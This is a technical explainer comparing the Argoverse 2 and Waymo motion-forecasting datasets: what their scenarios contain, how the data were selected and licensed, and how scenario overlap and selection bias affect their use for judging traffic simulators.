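# Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset: forecasting benchmarks and their use in judging driving simulators

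## Background: motion forecasting, traffic simulation and recorded driving

Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset are public collections of short recordings of real traffic, made by self-driving test vehicles in American cities. Argo AI and Waymo ran the vehicles and released the recordings for research on motion forecasting, which means predicting where road users will go in the next few seconds from their recent movement and a map. Researchers now also use the recordings to judge driving simulators, because people who test driving software in a simulator need its traffic to behave like real traffic. The main public test of this kind, the Sim Agents Challenge, opened in 2023 and uses Waymo's data. A good result there is some evidence that a simulator can substitute for real roads in testing, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the recordings contain and what the score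 measures.

### Why developers simulate traffic

The software of an autonomous vehicle (AV) works in stages. Perception turns camera images and lidar returns (distance measurements by laser) into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Forecasting predicts how those objects will move. Planning then picks a path for the AV, using the forecasts as its primary input (Wilson, Qi et al., *Argoverse 2*, 2023). A change to any stage can alter how the AV drives, and the developer wants to know whether the AV drives more safely before putting it on a public road.

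Simulation is a quick and cheap way to test driving software, and it puts no one at risk. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, consider it especially promising for estimating the software's safety from the outcomes of a large number of randomised trials against realistic traffic. To save computation, their challenge does not simulate cameras or lidar. It represents vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as boxes moving on a map, much as a perception system would report them.

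A trial can start from a log, the record of a real drive. The simulator recreates the scene at one moment in the log, and the new software takes control of the AV. The AV may then depart from the recorded drive in position, heading, speed or acceleration, which Montali and colleagues call pose divergence. This matters because the other people in the log were responding to how the AV originally drove, so the simulator needs some rule for what they do when it drives differently.

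### What the other road users do

Suppose an AV brakes earlier than it did in the log (the numbers here are invented). In the log, the AV and a car 20 metres behind it both travel at 15 metres per second. After three seconds, the AV starts to brake at a steady 3 metres per second squared for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The driver behind reacts one second later, brakes equally hard and stops 5 metres behind the AV. The new software detects the pedestrian sooner and starts to brake after one second instead of three, so the AV stops 30 metres short of its old stopping point.

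Under log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded paths whatever the AV does. The car behind still drives towards its old stopping point, which is now 25 metres beyond the AV's rear bumper, and hits the AV after about 4.7 seconds at a closing speed of 9 metres per second. A developer who trusted this result would conclude that early braking causes rear-end crashes, but the driver behind would have braked earlier too. Nobody in a replayed log yields in response to the AV, so log replay heavily overstates how aggressive people are, as Montali and colleagues find. The error grows with pose divergence and disappears if the AV exactly repeats its recorded behaviour. Log replay can also make the AV look better than it is, because a driver who gave way in the log will give way again even if the new software has done nothing to prompt it.

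Rule-based drivers do react. The best-known rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration at each moment from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. In its standard form it has no reaction delay and no lapses of attention. An IDM car behind the early-braking AV begins to slow as soon as the gap starts to shrink and always stops at its preset distance. Montali and colleagues call such drivers overly accommodating, and a planner that braked sharply for no reason would look fairly harmless among them.

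Learned sim agents are meant to fall between these extremes. A sim agent is a simulated road user controlled by a model that reacts to other road users, and a learned one gets its behaviour from recorded driving. Some developers train sim agents only to imitate the recordings; others also train them in simulation so that they learn to recover from their own mistakes. A learned agent can also behave differently each time the scene runs, and each run produces one complete simulated future, or rollout. In most rollouts the car behind the AV might brake in time, in some it might change lane, and in a few it might brake too late and hit the AV. Removing those collisions would be a mistake, because distracted drivers exist, as Montali and colleagues point out, and a poor planner ought to collide with some of them.

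A model that learns from real driving can still behave unrealistically. It can copy ordinary car-following very well but respond wrongly to a kind of braking that is rare in its training data. The faults of log replay and the IDM are fairly easy to predict from how they work, but a learned agent's faults are much harder to predict, so it has to be tested against data.

### Forecasting, open loop and closed loop

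Forecasting and simulation are different problems, though both start from a scene and produce future movement. A forecasting model receives a map and a short stretch of each road user's track (its positions over time). It returns several candidate futures, because a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight. People don't need to label the right answers for training, because the recording shows what happened next.

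Many models forecast each road user separately. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue that the AV needs a joint prediction for everyone involved in merges, lane changes and unprotected turns. One of their examples is a car that waits for a pedestrian to finish crossing before it turns. A model that treats the two separately may reasonably predict a fair chance that the car turns now and a fair chance that the pedestrian walks now, even though they would collide if both did.

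The larger difference between forecasting and simulation is when the model receives information about the scene. In open loop, it receives only the starting scene, from which it predicts the AV's path for the next eight seconds and then every other road user's path for the same period. In closed loop, the model predicts only the next small step for each road user, the simulator moves them, and the model receives the updated scene before predicting the next step. The Sim Agents Challenge requires closed loop, with ten steps a second for eight seconds. Its rules also require that the AV's move at each step be independent of the other road users' moves, given the same past. The reason, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, is that the traffic model should, in principle, still work when a developer plugs in a new release of the driving software.

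In the braking example, an open-loop model fixes the following car's full eight-second path before the AV starts to brake. The model may predict the braking correctly. If it predicts that the AV won't brake, the following car hits the AV as it does under log replay, though it follows a predicted path instead of a recorded one.

Closed loop avoids this and brings a difficulty of its own. A forecasting model trained in open loop has only ever started from positions that real drivers reached. In a closed-loop simulation it starts each step from its own previous output. If it puts a car slightly too far to the left, the next input already looks a little unlike anything in the training data, the next error may be larger, and the model has had no practice at getting back. Montali and colleagues give this limited ability to recover as one reason why a forecasting model does not automatically make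 a good sim agent. They also compare both tasks with planning:

| Task | Whose movement | Evaluation | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Many road users | Open loop | Accurate positions, and coverage of the plausible alternatives |
| Planning | The AV | Closed loop | Safety, comfort and progress |
| Simulation | All road users, including the AV | Closed loop | A realistic distribution of futures |

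### What it means to reproduce real traffic

"A realistic distribution of futures" has a precise meaning. Let $S$ be a starting scene: the map, the traffic signals and everyone's movement up to now. Real traffic could continue from $S$ in many ways, and $p(F \mid S)$ is the probability that it continues with the particular future $F$. A simulator also produces different futures on different runs, with probabilities $q(F \mid S)$. The simulator reproduces real traffic if

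$$q(F \mid S) = p(F \mid S)$$

for every starting scene and every future. This is Waymo's definition too: a simulator is realistic when its distribution of driving scenarios and the real one are the same.

So the simulator has to produce the right futures in the right proportions. Suppose that of a hundred drivers behind the early-braking AV, 85 would brake in time, 12 would change lane and 3 would brake too late. A simulator in which all hundred brake in time does not meet the definition, and neither does one in which 20 brake too late, even though each of its rollouts might look natural on its own. Realism is also different from good driving. Montali and colleagues note that collision rate alone cannot measure realism, because a simulator can eliminate collisions by keeping everyone still.

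Nobody can observe $p$, because each scene happens only once. The log records what one driver behind the AV did and doesn't show what the other ninety-nine would have done. The simulator can run from the same start any number of times, so the comparison is between a whole distribution and a single draw. If the log shows a lane change, a simulator with the correct proportions matches it in only 12 rollouts out of 100. On that scene, it scores worse than a badly wrong simulator that produces a lane change every time and so matches the log perfectly.

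Pooling many scenes partly solves this problem. A simulator that always predicts the lane change will be wrong in most other scenes of the same kind. Over thousands of scenes, a simulator that predicts outcomes in the right proportions will, on average, assign a higher log-probability to what was recorded. The Sim Agents Challenge uses this principle, but it compares a handful of measurements, such as speed and distance to other objects, because complete futures have far too many dimensions.

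The recordings show how people behaved around the AVs that Argo AI and Waymo were running at the time, which also limits their use for testing new driving software. The Waymo recordings mix manual and autonomous driving without labelling which is which, according to Waymo's *Motion* page. A simulator could match the recorded distribution closely and still be wrong about how people respond to an AV that brakes two seconds earlier than the recorded ones, because the recordings contain few cases like it.

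### Who made the datasets, and why

Argo AI was a Pittsburgh company that developed self-driving technology with money from Ford and Volkswagen. It released the first Argoverse datasets in 2019 with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The recordings for Argoverse 2 date from 2020 and 2021, and the company released them in March 2022. Wilson and colleagues explain that the field needed a harder forecasting test because scores on the first had begun to level off. They also held that "much of driving is boring" and wanted researchers to work on the difficult moments, so they searched the company's logs for unusual behaviour instead of sampling at random. Argoverse 2 consists of four datasets, according to Argoverse's *Overview*. The Motion Forecasting Dataset, which has 250,000 short scenarios, is the one that matters for judging simulated traffic.

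Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, released the Waymo Open Dataset for perception research in August 2019 and added motion recordings in March 2021. In the announcement, Waymo gave much the same reason as Argo AI, that most everyday driving is uneventful and teaches a model little about unusual situations. Ettinger and colleagues put more weight on interaction. They wanted recordings with marked pairs of road users responding to each other, whereas most existing datasets were designed for predicting one road user at a time. Waymo launched two forecasting competitions with the release, one for individual road users and one for interacting pairs. The Sim Agents Challenge reused the recordings two years later.

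### How the datasets stand now

Argo AI closed in October 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen changed their strategies and Ford turned to driver-assistance technology that it considered more achievable (Raymunt, 2022). Many employees would get the chance to work at one of the two carmakers, according to the closing statement quoted in *Ford, VW End Self-Driving Operations, Argo Closed* (Hope, 2022).

Although the company has closed, as of December 2026 Argoverse lists a team from several universities and companies that still supports the datasets and runs new competitions. The 2026 competitions covered tasks other than forecasting. Argoverse's *AV2 2026 Scene Flow Challenge Announcement* invited methods for estimating the motion of individual lidar points. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a contest in scenario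 mining, the search for particular situations in driving logs.

Argoverse 2 used to withhold the futures of its test scenarios and score entries on a server, so that entrants could not tune their models to the test data. Argoverse has now released those futures because its team is moving away from hosted servers. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) uses futures downloaded on 26 October 2026 and reports that all modelling choices were made on other scenarios. Readers of any new Argoverse 2 result have to rely on assurances of this kind, because researchers can now see the test futures while developing their models.

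The licence also limits use to non-commercial purposes, and Argoverse gives examples of what is and isn't allowed. A researcher at an AV company may train and evaluate a method on the data and publish the comparison, but an engineer at the same company may not use the data to train even a prototype for its test track. A company that wants to check its own simulator in private falls between these cases, and would do well to find out whether the licence permits this before it starts.

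Waymo still updates its motion data. The latest version, released in October 2025, adds examples of routes that the AV could validly have taken. The last formal competition round closed on 22 May 2025, with $72,000 in prizes across all its contests (Waymo, 2025). Waymo held no round in 2026, but on its *Challenges* page it describes the leaderboards as "fully active" and encourages researchers to keep submitting. It also keeps the futures of the test scenarios hidden, so simulator builders can still get a score on recordings whose outcomes they have never seen.

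## What a scenario in each dataset contains

Both datasets record a list of road users, their positions ten times a second, and a map, which is the form of data that a simulator of moving boxes works with. They differ in the other details they give, and these determine which kinds of unrealistic driving a test can detect. Argoverse 2, for example, doesn't give enough detail to measure directly whether two cars touched or whether a driver ran a red light.

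### An Argoverse 2 scenario

An Argoverse 2 scenario lasts 11 seconds and comes as two files, one with the tracks and one with the map. The track file contains the city's name and a track for every object the AV observed nearby. Tracks are sampled ten times a second, so a complete track has 110 states. The first 50 cover the five seconds given to a forecasting model, and the other 60 cover the six seconds it has to predict.

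According to Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting* page, each state gives the two-dimensional position of the object's centre, along with the object's heading and velocity. A car driving along the map's y axis might have a position of (1203.4, 88.1) in metres, a heading of 1.57 radians and a velocity of (0, 8.0) in metres per second. In the next state, a tenth of a second later, its y coordinate would be 88.9. Users can work out acceleration and rate of turning from successive states.

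Many tracks are incomplete, because cars drive out of range or pass behind other objects. Wilson and colleagues report that the average scenario has 73 tracks and the average track lasts 5.16 seconds. Every track therefore carries a label for its role and quality. One track in each scenario is the focal agent, the road user whose behaviour Argo AI's selection software rated most interesting among those visible for all 11 seconds. The scored agents are the other complete tracks within 30 metres of the AV. The rest are either context for the forecasting model or fragments, which may contain only a few observations. The focal and scored agents are the best ones for comparing simulated with recorded driving, since many of the other tracks lack a complete recorded future.

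Argoverse 2 has ten object types. Five cover moving objects: vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. The other five include construction objects, riderless bicycles and an "unknown" type. The forecasting tests score only the moving types, but the static ones can help explain what people did, such as why a car swerved.

The map covers the area within 100 metres of the AV's path. It divides the road into short lane segments and records each segment's left and right boundaries, the paint on them, the kinds of vehicle allowed to use it, and links to the lanes beside and after it. It also marks crosswalks and the drivable area, which includes shoulders and other places where a car could physically go. A user can check the map to see whether a simulated car leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way along a lane or crosses a double yellow line.

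The Argoverse 2 motion scenarios contain no camera data, lidar data or 3D boxes, although people can easily attribute features of the other three Argoverse 2 datasets to them. According to Argoverse, the Sensor Dataset has 1,000 recordings of 15 seconds each, with camera images, lidar and labelled 3D boxes. The Lidar Dataset has 20,000 recordings of 30 seconds each, without object labels, and the Map Change Dataset has 1,000 longer recordings for detecting out-of-date maps. The Sensor Dataset covers only about four hours of driving, compared with 763 hours in the motion data.

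### A Waymo scenario

Waymo released 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each and cut them into shorter scenarios. Each scenario has ten past samples, one current sample and 80 future samples. These 91 samples cover 9.1 seconds, which Waymo often rounds to nine on its pages.

Each state gives a position in three dimensions, a velocity, a heading, and the length, width and height of a box around the object. A flag shows whether Waymo has a measurement for that step, so a car that disappears behind a truck leaves a marked gap in its track. The file also identifies the AV's own track, up to eight objects for a forecasting model to predict, and up to two that interact with each other. The only object types are vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. Buses count as vehicles, although a user can pick out most of them by the length of their boxes. Traffic cones have no type, so when a car steers around a row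 of them, the data doesn't show why.

For every time step, the file gives the state of the traffic signals and the lane that each one controls. Waymo's *tf.Example Format* page lists the possible states as stop, caution and go, the same three for arrows, two flashing states, and "unknown", so the colour of some lights may be missing.

Waymo's map contains lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs, speed bumps and driveways. *trajdata* (Ivanovic, Song and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of driving and pedestrian datasets, reports many gaps in the links between lane centres and lane boundaries. These gaps made it hard to reconstruct the area of a lane, so the paper leaves Waymo's maps out of its map analysis. A user can still check whether a simulated car crosses the road edge, but it is harder to check whether the car stays in its lane.

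Ivanovic and colleagues also found that Waymo's tracks appear to stop 75 to 80 metres from the AV, perhaps because Waymo removed poor data on distant objects. If the AV and an oncoming car each travel at 15 metres per second, they close an 80-metre gap in less than three seconds, well before the eight-second future ends. Oncoming cars that meet the AV later than that are missing from the starting scene. Montali and colleagues explain that the Sim Agents Challenge doesn't require entrants to simulate these cars, because the public test files contain only objects seen before the simulation starts. The simulated road may therefore have less oncoming traffic towards the end than the real one did.

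Waymo also supplies sensor data for only the first second of each scenario. The lidar data are distance measurements. Instead of camera images, Waymo provides embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computed from the images. A forecasting model can use them as input, but a person cannot look at them to see, for example, whether a car had its indicator on.

A Waymo scenario has no field for city, weather or time of day. Its timestamps start at zero, and each scene has its own arbitrary coordinate origin. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the record alone whether a simulator does worse at night or in a particular city. Argoverse 2 does at least name the city.

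### Sizes, contents and terms compared

The table's split sizes come from *Efficient Motion Prediction* (2024) for Argoverse 2 and from Montali and colleagues for Waymo. The Argoverse 2 splits total 249,880, which Argoverse rounds to 250,000.

| | Argoverse 2 motion data | Waymo motion data |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 763 hours | 574 hours |
| Length of a scenario | 11 s (110 samples) | 9.1 s (91 samples) |
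| Past and future | 5 s and 6 s | 1.1 s, including the current sample, and 8 s |
| Training scenarios | 199,908 | 486,995 |
| Validation scenarios | 24,988 | 44,097 |
| Test scenarios | 24,984 | 44,920 |
| Test futures | Public | Hidden |
| State of an object | 2D position, heading, velocity | 3D position, heading, velocity, box size |
| Object types | 10 | 3 |
| Marked for prediction | One focal agent, plus scored agents | Up to 8 objects, or one interacting pair |
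| Traffic lights | None | State at each step |
| Stop signs | None | In the map |
| Sensor data | None | First second only |
| Download size | 58 GB | 1.4 TB in 2021, before Waymo added lidar |
| Licence | Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Waymo's own non-commercial licence |

Both datasets have a training set for building models, a validation set for checking them during development and a test set for the final score. The split also matters for simulators, because a learned sim agent can memorise training scenes and look more realistic on them than on scenes it hasn't seen.

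Waymo's eight-second future gives a simulated driver more time to make mistakes than Argoverse 2's six-second future. But Waymo's shorter past gives the model less information, since a car that has waited ten seconds for a gap looks the same as one that stopped a second ago. Argoverse 2 shows five seconds of past, which reveals more about what a driver was doing.

### What the missing fields prevent

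The most serious omission from Argoverse 2 is the size of each object. Without it, the distance between two cars' centres doesn't show whether the cars have collided. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users can assume reasonable sizes based on the object type. *FJMP* (2022), a forecasting paper that needed sizes to label which road users interact, assumes that every vehicle is 4.0 metres long and 2.0 metres wide, every bus 12.5 by 2.5 metres and every pedestrian 0.7 metres square.

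These sizes are reasonable for labelling interactions but too crude for counting collisions. Suppose a pickup 5.8 metres long waits behind a car 4.8 metres long, with their centres 6 metres apart. The real gap is 0.7 metres, but the assumed lengths make it 2 metres. If a simulated driver lets the pickup roll forward 1 metre, it would hit a real car, but the test would still show a gap of 1 metre. The assumed sizes can also produce false collisions. Two cars 1.8 metres wide can pass with their centres 1.9 metres apart, but they overlap if each is assumed to be 2.0 metres wide. Trucks are a particular problem because Argoverse 2 has no type for them, and a truck labelled as a vehicle would get the length of a small car.

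A user can estimate how often the collision test reports false collisions by running it on the recorded tracks first. Real collisions are so rare that nearly all the collisions it finds in those tracks will be false. This check doesn't measure how many simulated collisions the test misses, so a low collision count on Argoverse 2 is weak evidence that a simulator's drivers keep safe distances. In the Waymo data, a user can test directly whether two boxes overlap. The box sizes are estimates too, and they can change slightly from one sample to the next, so the Sim Agents Challenge fixes each object's size at its last value before the simulation starts.

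Argoverse 2 also has no traffic-light data. Its documentation lists no signals among the fields of a scenario or the contents of the map. *CAMNet* (2025), which uses the dataset for forecasting, names the lack of traffic lights and road signs as a limitation. Suppose a recorded car waits at a junction for the first seven seconds and drives off when the light turns green, while a simulated car in the same scene drives off after six seconds. The simulated car has run a red light, but without signal data the early start looks like an ordinary difference in timing. Users can sometimes infer the light from the movement of other traffic, but not when nobody else is at the junction.

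The lack of signal data also makes the simulator's task harder. Without the colour of the light, the simulator has to predict whether each car approaching a junction will stop. If it predicts this separately for each car, cars on crossing roads may all behave as though they had a green light. A user who sees this cannot tell whether the model is poor at driving or lacked the information.

A smaller problem is that Argoverse 2 gives positions without height, although its lane boundaries are three-dimensional, so a car on a bridge and a car on the road beneath it can have the same recorded position. An automatic test would count this as a collision unless the user works out from the map which road each car is on.

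Neither dataset records turn signals, brake lights or where people were looking, all of which drivers use to anticipate each other. A sim agent trained on either dataset can't learn from these cues, and tests on these recordings can't show whether it would respond properly to a car that signals before pulling out.

### Versions and licences

Waymo has changed its data several times, so results from different years may not be based on the same data. The first version had tracks and maps. Waymo added lane boundaries and the connections between lanes in August 2021, and lidar and driveways in March 2023. In March 2024, it added camera embeddings. It also corrected the lidar timestamps, because the lidar in some frames had not lined up with the map. In October 2024, Waymo improved the timing of the traffic-light states. This matters for simulators because if the data shows a light turning green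 slightly late, a driver who set off correctly will seem to have run a red light. The first Sim Agents Challenge used version 1.2.0, which was released before this correction.

The Creative Commons licence for Argoverse 2 lets anyone share modified copies for non-commercial use under the same terms. Waymo restricts copies of its data to people who have registered and accepted its licence. Researchers may publish models trained on Waymo's data, but only for non-commercial use, and nobody may use such a model to operate a vehicle or in a production system. Users must also agree not to bring intellectual-property claims against Waymo over anything they develop with the data.

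Waymo's licence allows benchmarking for a research publication but excludes work done mainly for commercial advantage. A company that wants to check its own simulator privately therefore probably needs the separate commercial licence, which Waymo offers on enquiry. Waymo's *About* page adds that the data are "not for evaluation of any real-life performance of any vehicle." A developer who wants to cite a good simulator score as evidence that a particular car is safe should take that statement seriously, even if the score is statistically sound.

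### How much driving the scenarios represent

Waymo's three splits hold 576,012 scenarios (486,995 + 44,097 + 44,920) of 9.1 seconds each, or about 1,456 hours in total. Waymo cut them from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, which total only 574 hours. The scenarios' total is about two and a half times as long because they overlap, so the same seconds appear in more than one scenario.

Waymo describes the overlap as varying, so the spacing in this example is only illustrative. If Waymo cut six scenarios from one segment, starting at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, a lane change 10 seconds into the segment would appear in the futures of the four scenarios that start at 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. A simulator that handles it badly may lose marks four times for one lane change. The interactions that Waymo looked for are especially likely to repeat in this way, because Ettinger and colleagues placed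 them close to the 10-second mark of each segment.

The overlap is much heavier in training than in testing. Waymo divided the data 70/15/15 between training, validation and test, but the scenario counts are closer to 85/8/8, so the division must refer to segments. That would give the training set about 72,300 segments with an average of 6.7 scenarios each, and the test set about 15,500 segments with an average of 2.9. Heavy overlap does little harm in training, since a model can learn something from seeing the same lane change at different points in time, but in testing it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

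A standard formula for grouped data shows by how much. If $n$ scenarios come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a simulator's scores on two scenarios from the same group, the number of independent scenarios that would give an equally precise average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

For the test set, $n$ is 44,920 and $m$ is about 2.9. If scores for scenarios from the same segment were uncorrelated, $\rho$ would be 0 and the test set would be equivalent to 44,920 independent scenarios. If those scores were always identical, $\rho$ would be 1 and the test set would be equivalent to about 15,500 independent scenarios, one for each segment. The actual value of $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, since a scenario that starts four seconds later shows much of the same traffic but poses a different problem. With a correlation of 0.5, the test set is equivalent to about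 23,000 independent scenarios, and the margin of error is 40 per cent wider than if all 44,920 were independent.

Even 15,500 scenarios are plenty for an average over the whole test set. The difference matters more for uncommon events. Twelve test scenarios with emergency braking may come from only four or five occasions of hard braking. In that case, a simulator that reproduces all twelve provides much weaker evidence than one that reproduces twelve separate occasions.

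Waymo also supplies the original 20-second segments for training, so users who want to avoid the overlap can cut their own scenarios from them. In *Waymo*, a guide for users of the SMARTS driving simulator, the developers recommend these longer files because they hold the full traffic capture. Each segment has room for two separate 9.1-second scenarios, which gives about 145,000 from the training data. A simulator builder who tests on these scenarios must make sure that the sim agents did not train on the same segments.

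Argoverse 2 avoids this problem because its scenarios don't overlap. It has fewer than half as many scenarios as Waymo but about a third more recorded driving. Its scenarios aren't fully independent either. Argo AI took up to two from each 30-second log, so some pairs show the same street and many of the same cars a few seconds apart. The splits are random, so unless Argo AI kept such pairs together, a model may have trained on the moments just before or after a test scenario.

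Separate recordings can also come from the same place. Wilson and colleagues note that many Argoverse 2 scenarios may show the same intersection. A simulator that happens to do well at that intersection would benefit from every scenario recorded there. Users can check for such repeats in Argoverse 2, where scenarios from one city share a coordinate system, but not from the Waymo coordinates, because each scene has its own origin.

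## How the scenarios were selected and how varied they are

Waymo and Argo AI both searched their driving logs for traffic that is hard to predict, so neither dataset is a random sample of driving. Turns, lane changes and close encounters are more common in the recordings than in ordinary traffic. This helps developers who need many difficult examples to train a sim agent, but it makes the datasets harder to use for judging a simulator. A realistic simulator should produce each kind of future as often as it occurs in real traffic, and neither company has published how much its search changed those frequencies.

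### How Waymo searched its logs

Waymo started with driving data that Ettinger and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude larger than the released dataset. The team first wrote predicates, which are statements about road users that a computer can check against a log. Examples include "agent A changed lanes at time t" and a statement that A and B crossed paths with a certain time gap and difference in heading. The team then combined predicates into longer SQL database queries.

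A query for an unprotected left turn might select cases where one car turned left at a junction, an oncoming car drove straight on, and the two crossed the same point less than three seconds apart. The three-second figure is made up for this example. Ettinger and colleagues give no thresholds, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how close an encounter had to be to count.

The team searched for nine kinds of interaction: merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, left turns at junctions, right turns at junctions, vehicle-pedestrian encounters, vehicle-cyclist encounters, pairs that came very close, and pairs with high acceleration.

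Waymo searched for segments that contain an interaction, but many of the 9.1-second scenarios cut from them leave it out of the future that a model has to predict. In the standard validation and test sets, scenarios start 0, 5 and 10 seconds into the segment, and the future begins one second after the start. The interaction lies close to the 10-second mark, so the first scenario usually ends before it, the second has it about four seconds into the future, and the third has it in the past. Interactions last several seconds, so these boundaries are approximate, but only about a third of the standard test scenarios centre on the event that Waymo searched for. The Sim Agents Challenge uses this test set. Training scenarios start at 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, and five of those seven have the event in the future.

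Waymo also offers interactive validation and test sets, with starts at 4, 5 and 6 seconds, in which a forecasting model predicts only the marked pair. In choosing which road users to predict in the standard sets, Waymo favoured those that turned or changed speed, and included at least two of each type where it could. Statistics about these road users therefore overstate how much turning and braking happens in the whole scene.

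### How Argo AI scored its tracks

Argo AI's starting material was already selective. Wilson and colleagues took logs that carried tags for interesting or hard-to-forecast events, trimmed each to 30 seconds, and ran software that scored every track on five counts:

- Object type: the team wanted enough of the rarer road users, such as motorcyclists, to train and test on.
- Kinematics: sharp turns and strong braking or acceleration scored highly.
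- Map complexity: so did lane changes, paths through junctions and other complicated parts of the road.
- Social context: a track scored more if it passed through a dense group of other road users.
- Relation to the AV: a track scored more if it crossed the route that the AV meant to take.

The software then looked for 11-second windows in which at least one of the candidate tracks was complete, and made the highest scorer among them the focal agent. Wilson and colleagues don't say how much each criterion contributed to the total score. A track can score high without unusual movement. A motorcyclist riding at a steady speed through a crowded junction, across the AV's route, could do well on every criterion except kinematics.

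Requiring a complete track also biases the selection towards slow traffic and cars going the same way as the AV. If the AV and an oncoming car each travel at 15 metres per second, their relative position changes by 330 metres in 11 seconds, and the AV would have to track the other car over that whole distance. A car that stays 20 metres ahead of the AV is in view throughout.

### What the searches did to the frequencies

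Let $p(x)$ be the share of a company's driving that consists of scenarios of kind $x$, and let $s(x)$ be the selection rate, the chance that such a scenario enters the dataset. The share of the dataset that consists of kind $x$ is then proportional to $s(x)\,p(x)$. Written out in full, it is

$$d(x) = \frac{s(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_y s(y)\,p(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all kinds of scenario.

As an invented example, if a manoeuvre makes up 2 per cent of driving and the search keeps it ten times as often as everything else, its share of the dataset is $0.02 \times 10 / (0.02 \times 10 + 0.98 \times 1)$, or about 17 per cent. A researcher who treated the dataset as ordinary traffic would think the manoeuvre more than eight times as common as it is.

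Nobody can work out from the 17 per cent how common the manoeuvre is in real driving. A manoeuvre that makes up 0.2 per cent of driving would reach about 17 per cent of the dataset if it were kept a hundred times as often as everything else, and so would one that makes up 17 per cent of driving and was kept at the same rate as everything else. Survey researchers correct for uneven selection by weighting each case by $1/s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is its selection rate, which they know because they designed the sample. Waymo and Argo AI have published neither their selection rates nor a random sample of logs from which others could estimate them. Where the selection rate is zero, as it may be for a quiet road on which nobody interacts, no weighting can recover the missing scenarios.

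Even if we knew $s(x)$, we could recover only what the companies' own vehicles encountered. The companies chose where and when to drive to suit their development of self-driving cars, and other drivers could see that these were test vehicles.

For training, a distorted selection of scenes can be an advantage. In *ScenarioNet*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained driving software in simulation on 40,000 scenes. Some of the software trained on recorded scenes, some on synthetic ones, and some on an equal mixture. When tested on unseen recorded scenes from Boston, the software trained on the mixture had the highest success rate. Nearly every synthetic scene had bends, compared with about a fifth of the recorded ones, and Li and colleagues think the extra practice on bends explains the result.

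### Selection by what happened next

A simulator doesn't have to reproduce how often each starting scene occurs. It receives the starting scene $S$ and has to produce futures $F$ in the right proportions, so it might seem that over-representing busy junctions does no harm. That would be true if the companies had chosen scenarios only by how they started. They chose them largely by what people went on to do. Among scenarios with the same start, the share with future $F$ is

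$$d(F \mid S) = \frac{s(S,F)\,p(F \mid S)}{\sum_{F'} s(S,F')\,p(F' \mid S)}$$

The dataset has the real proportions if $s$ depends only on $S$, because $s$ then cancels, but it does not cancel if it also depends on $F$.

In another invented case, 10 of 100 drivers stuck behind a slow truck change lanes in the next few seconds and 90 stay where they are. The search keeps a scenario five times as often if the driver changes lanes. Lane changes then make up $50/(50 + 90)$, or about 36 per cent, of the recorded futures. A simulator in which 10 per cent of drivers change lanes reproduces real traffic, but on these recordings it would score worse than a simulator in which 36 per cent do.

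A sim agent that learns from the training set will learn the higher rate and score better for it on the test set, because Waymo selected both sets in the same way. The score therefore doesn't reveal the error, which shows up later, when a developer tests new driving software among sim agents that pull out too often and concludes that the software brakes too much.

The size of this effect in the Waymo data is unknown, but it probably varies across road users and scenarios. A segment has about 74 tracks, and the search picked it for what two of them did, so the other road users are closer to an ordinary sample, though of busy places. The effect should also be strongest in scenarios that start five seconds into the segment, when the event is still to come, and weaker in those that start at 10 seconds, when most of it has already happened and belongs to $S$. A company with its own randomly sampled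 logs could check this by counting the lane changes that follow comparable starting situations in both datasets.

### Evidence that the searches found interactions

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the road users in each marked pair influence each other. They trained a model that can forecast road user B's motion either from the scene alone or from the scene plus the path that road user A later took. If A has no influence on B, knowing A's path does not change the forecast. They measured the change by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. The divergence was greater than 10 for 73 per cent of pairs in the interactive validation set, compared with 48 per cent in the standard one. It was greater than 50 for 45 and 28 per cent, respectively.

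A divergence of 10 can come from fairly small differences at each step, because it covers the full eight seconds. As a rough guide, if both forecasts are bell curves of the same width at each of the 80 steps, and the steps are independent, a shift of half a standard deviation at every step gives a divergence of $80 \times 0.5^2/2 = 10$.

The result is decent evidence that the marked pairs interact more than other pairs. It is weak evidence of how the dataset differs from ordinary driving, because both validation sets come from segments that Waymo had already mined. The standard set also includes pairs at opposite ends of a junction that don't affect each other, which lowers its figure. Knowing A's path can also improve the forecast for B even if neither affects the other. For example, if A drives off at a junction, the light has probably turned green, so B in the next lane will go too.

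A cruder check gives a similar result. Ettinger and colleagues assumed that each vehicle to be predicted would keep its current velocity while everyone else followed their recorded paths. In the standard validation set, 38.4 per cent of these vehicles would have overlapped another road user during the eight seconds, compared with 44.2 per cent in the interactive set. Drivers in both sets therefore had to adjust to the road and to each other. For pedestrians, the figures were almost the same, at 29.8 and 30.6 per cent.

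Wilson and colleagues ran a forecasting model called WIMP on Argoverse 2's test scenarios and compared its miss rate (the share of cases in which no forecast ended near the true position) with the focal agents' interestingness scores. Agents with higher scores were harder to forecast. Argoverse 2's focal agents also scored higher overall than those in the first Argoverse forecasting dataset. Movement that is hard to forecast isn't necessarily dangerous, however, since a driver approaching a fork in the road is hard to forecast even if both branches are empty.

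### Cities, roads and road users

The two companies describe variety in different units, so the table uses comparable units where possible. The counts come from Wilson and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues. The last row is the average number of tracks multiplied by their average length, divided by the length of the recording.
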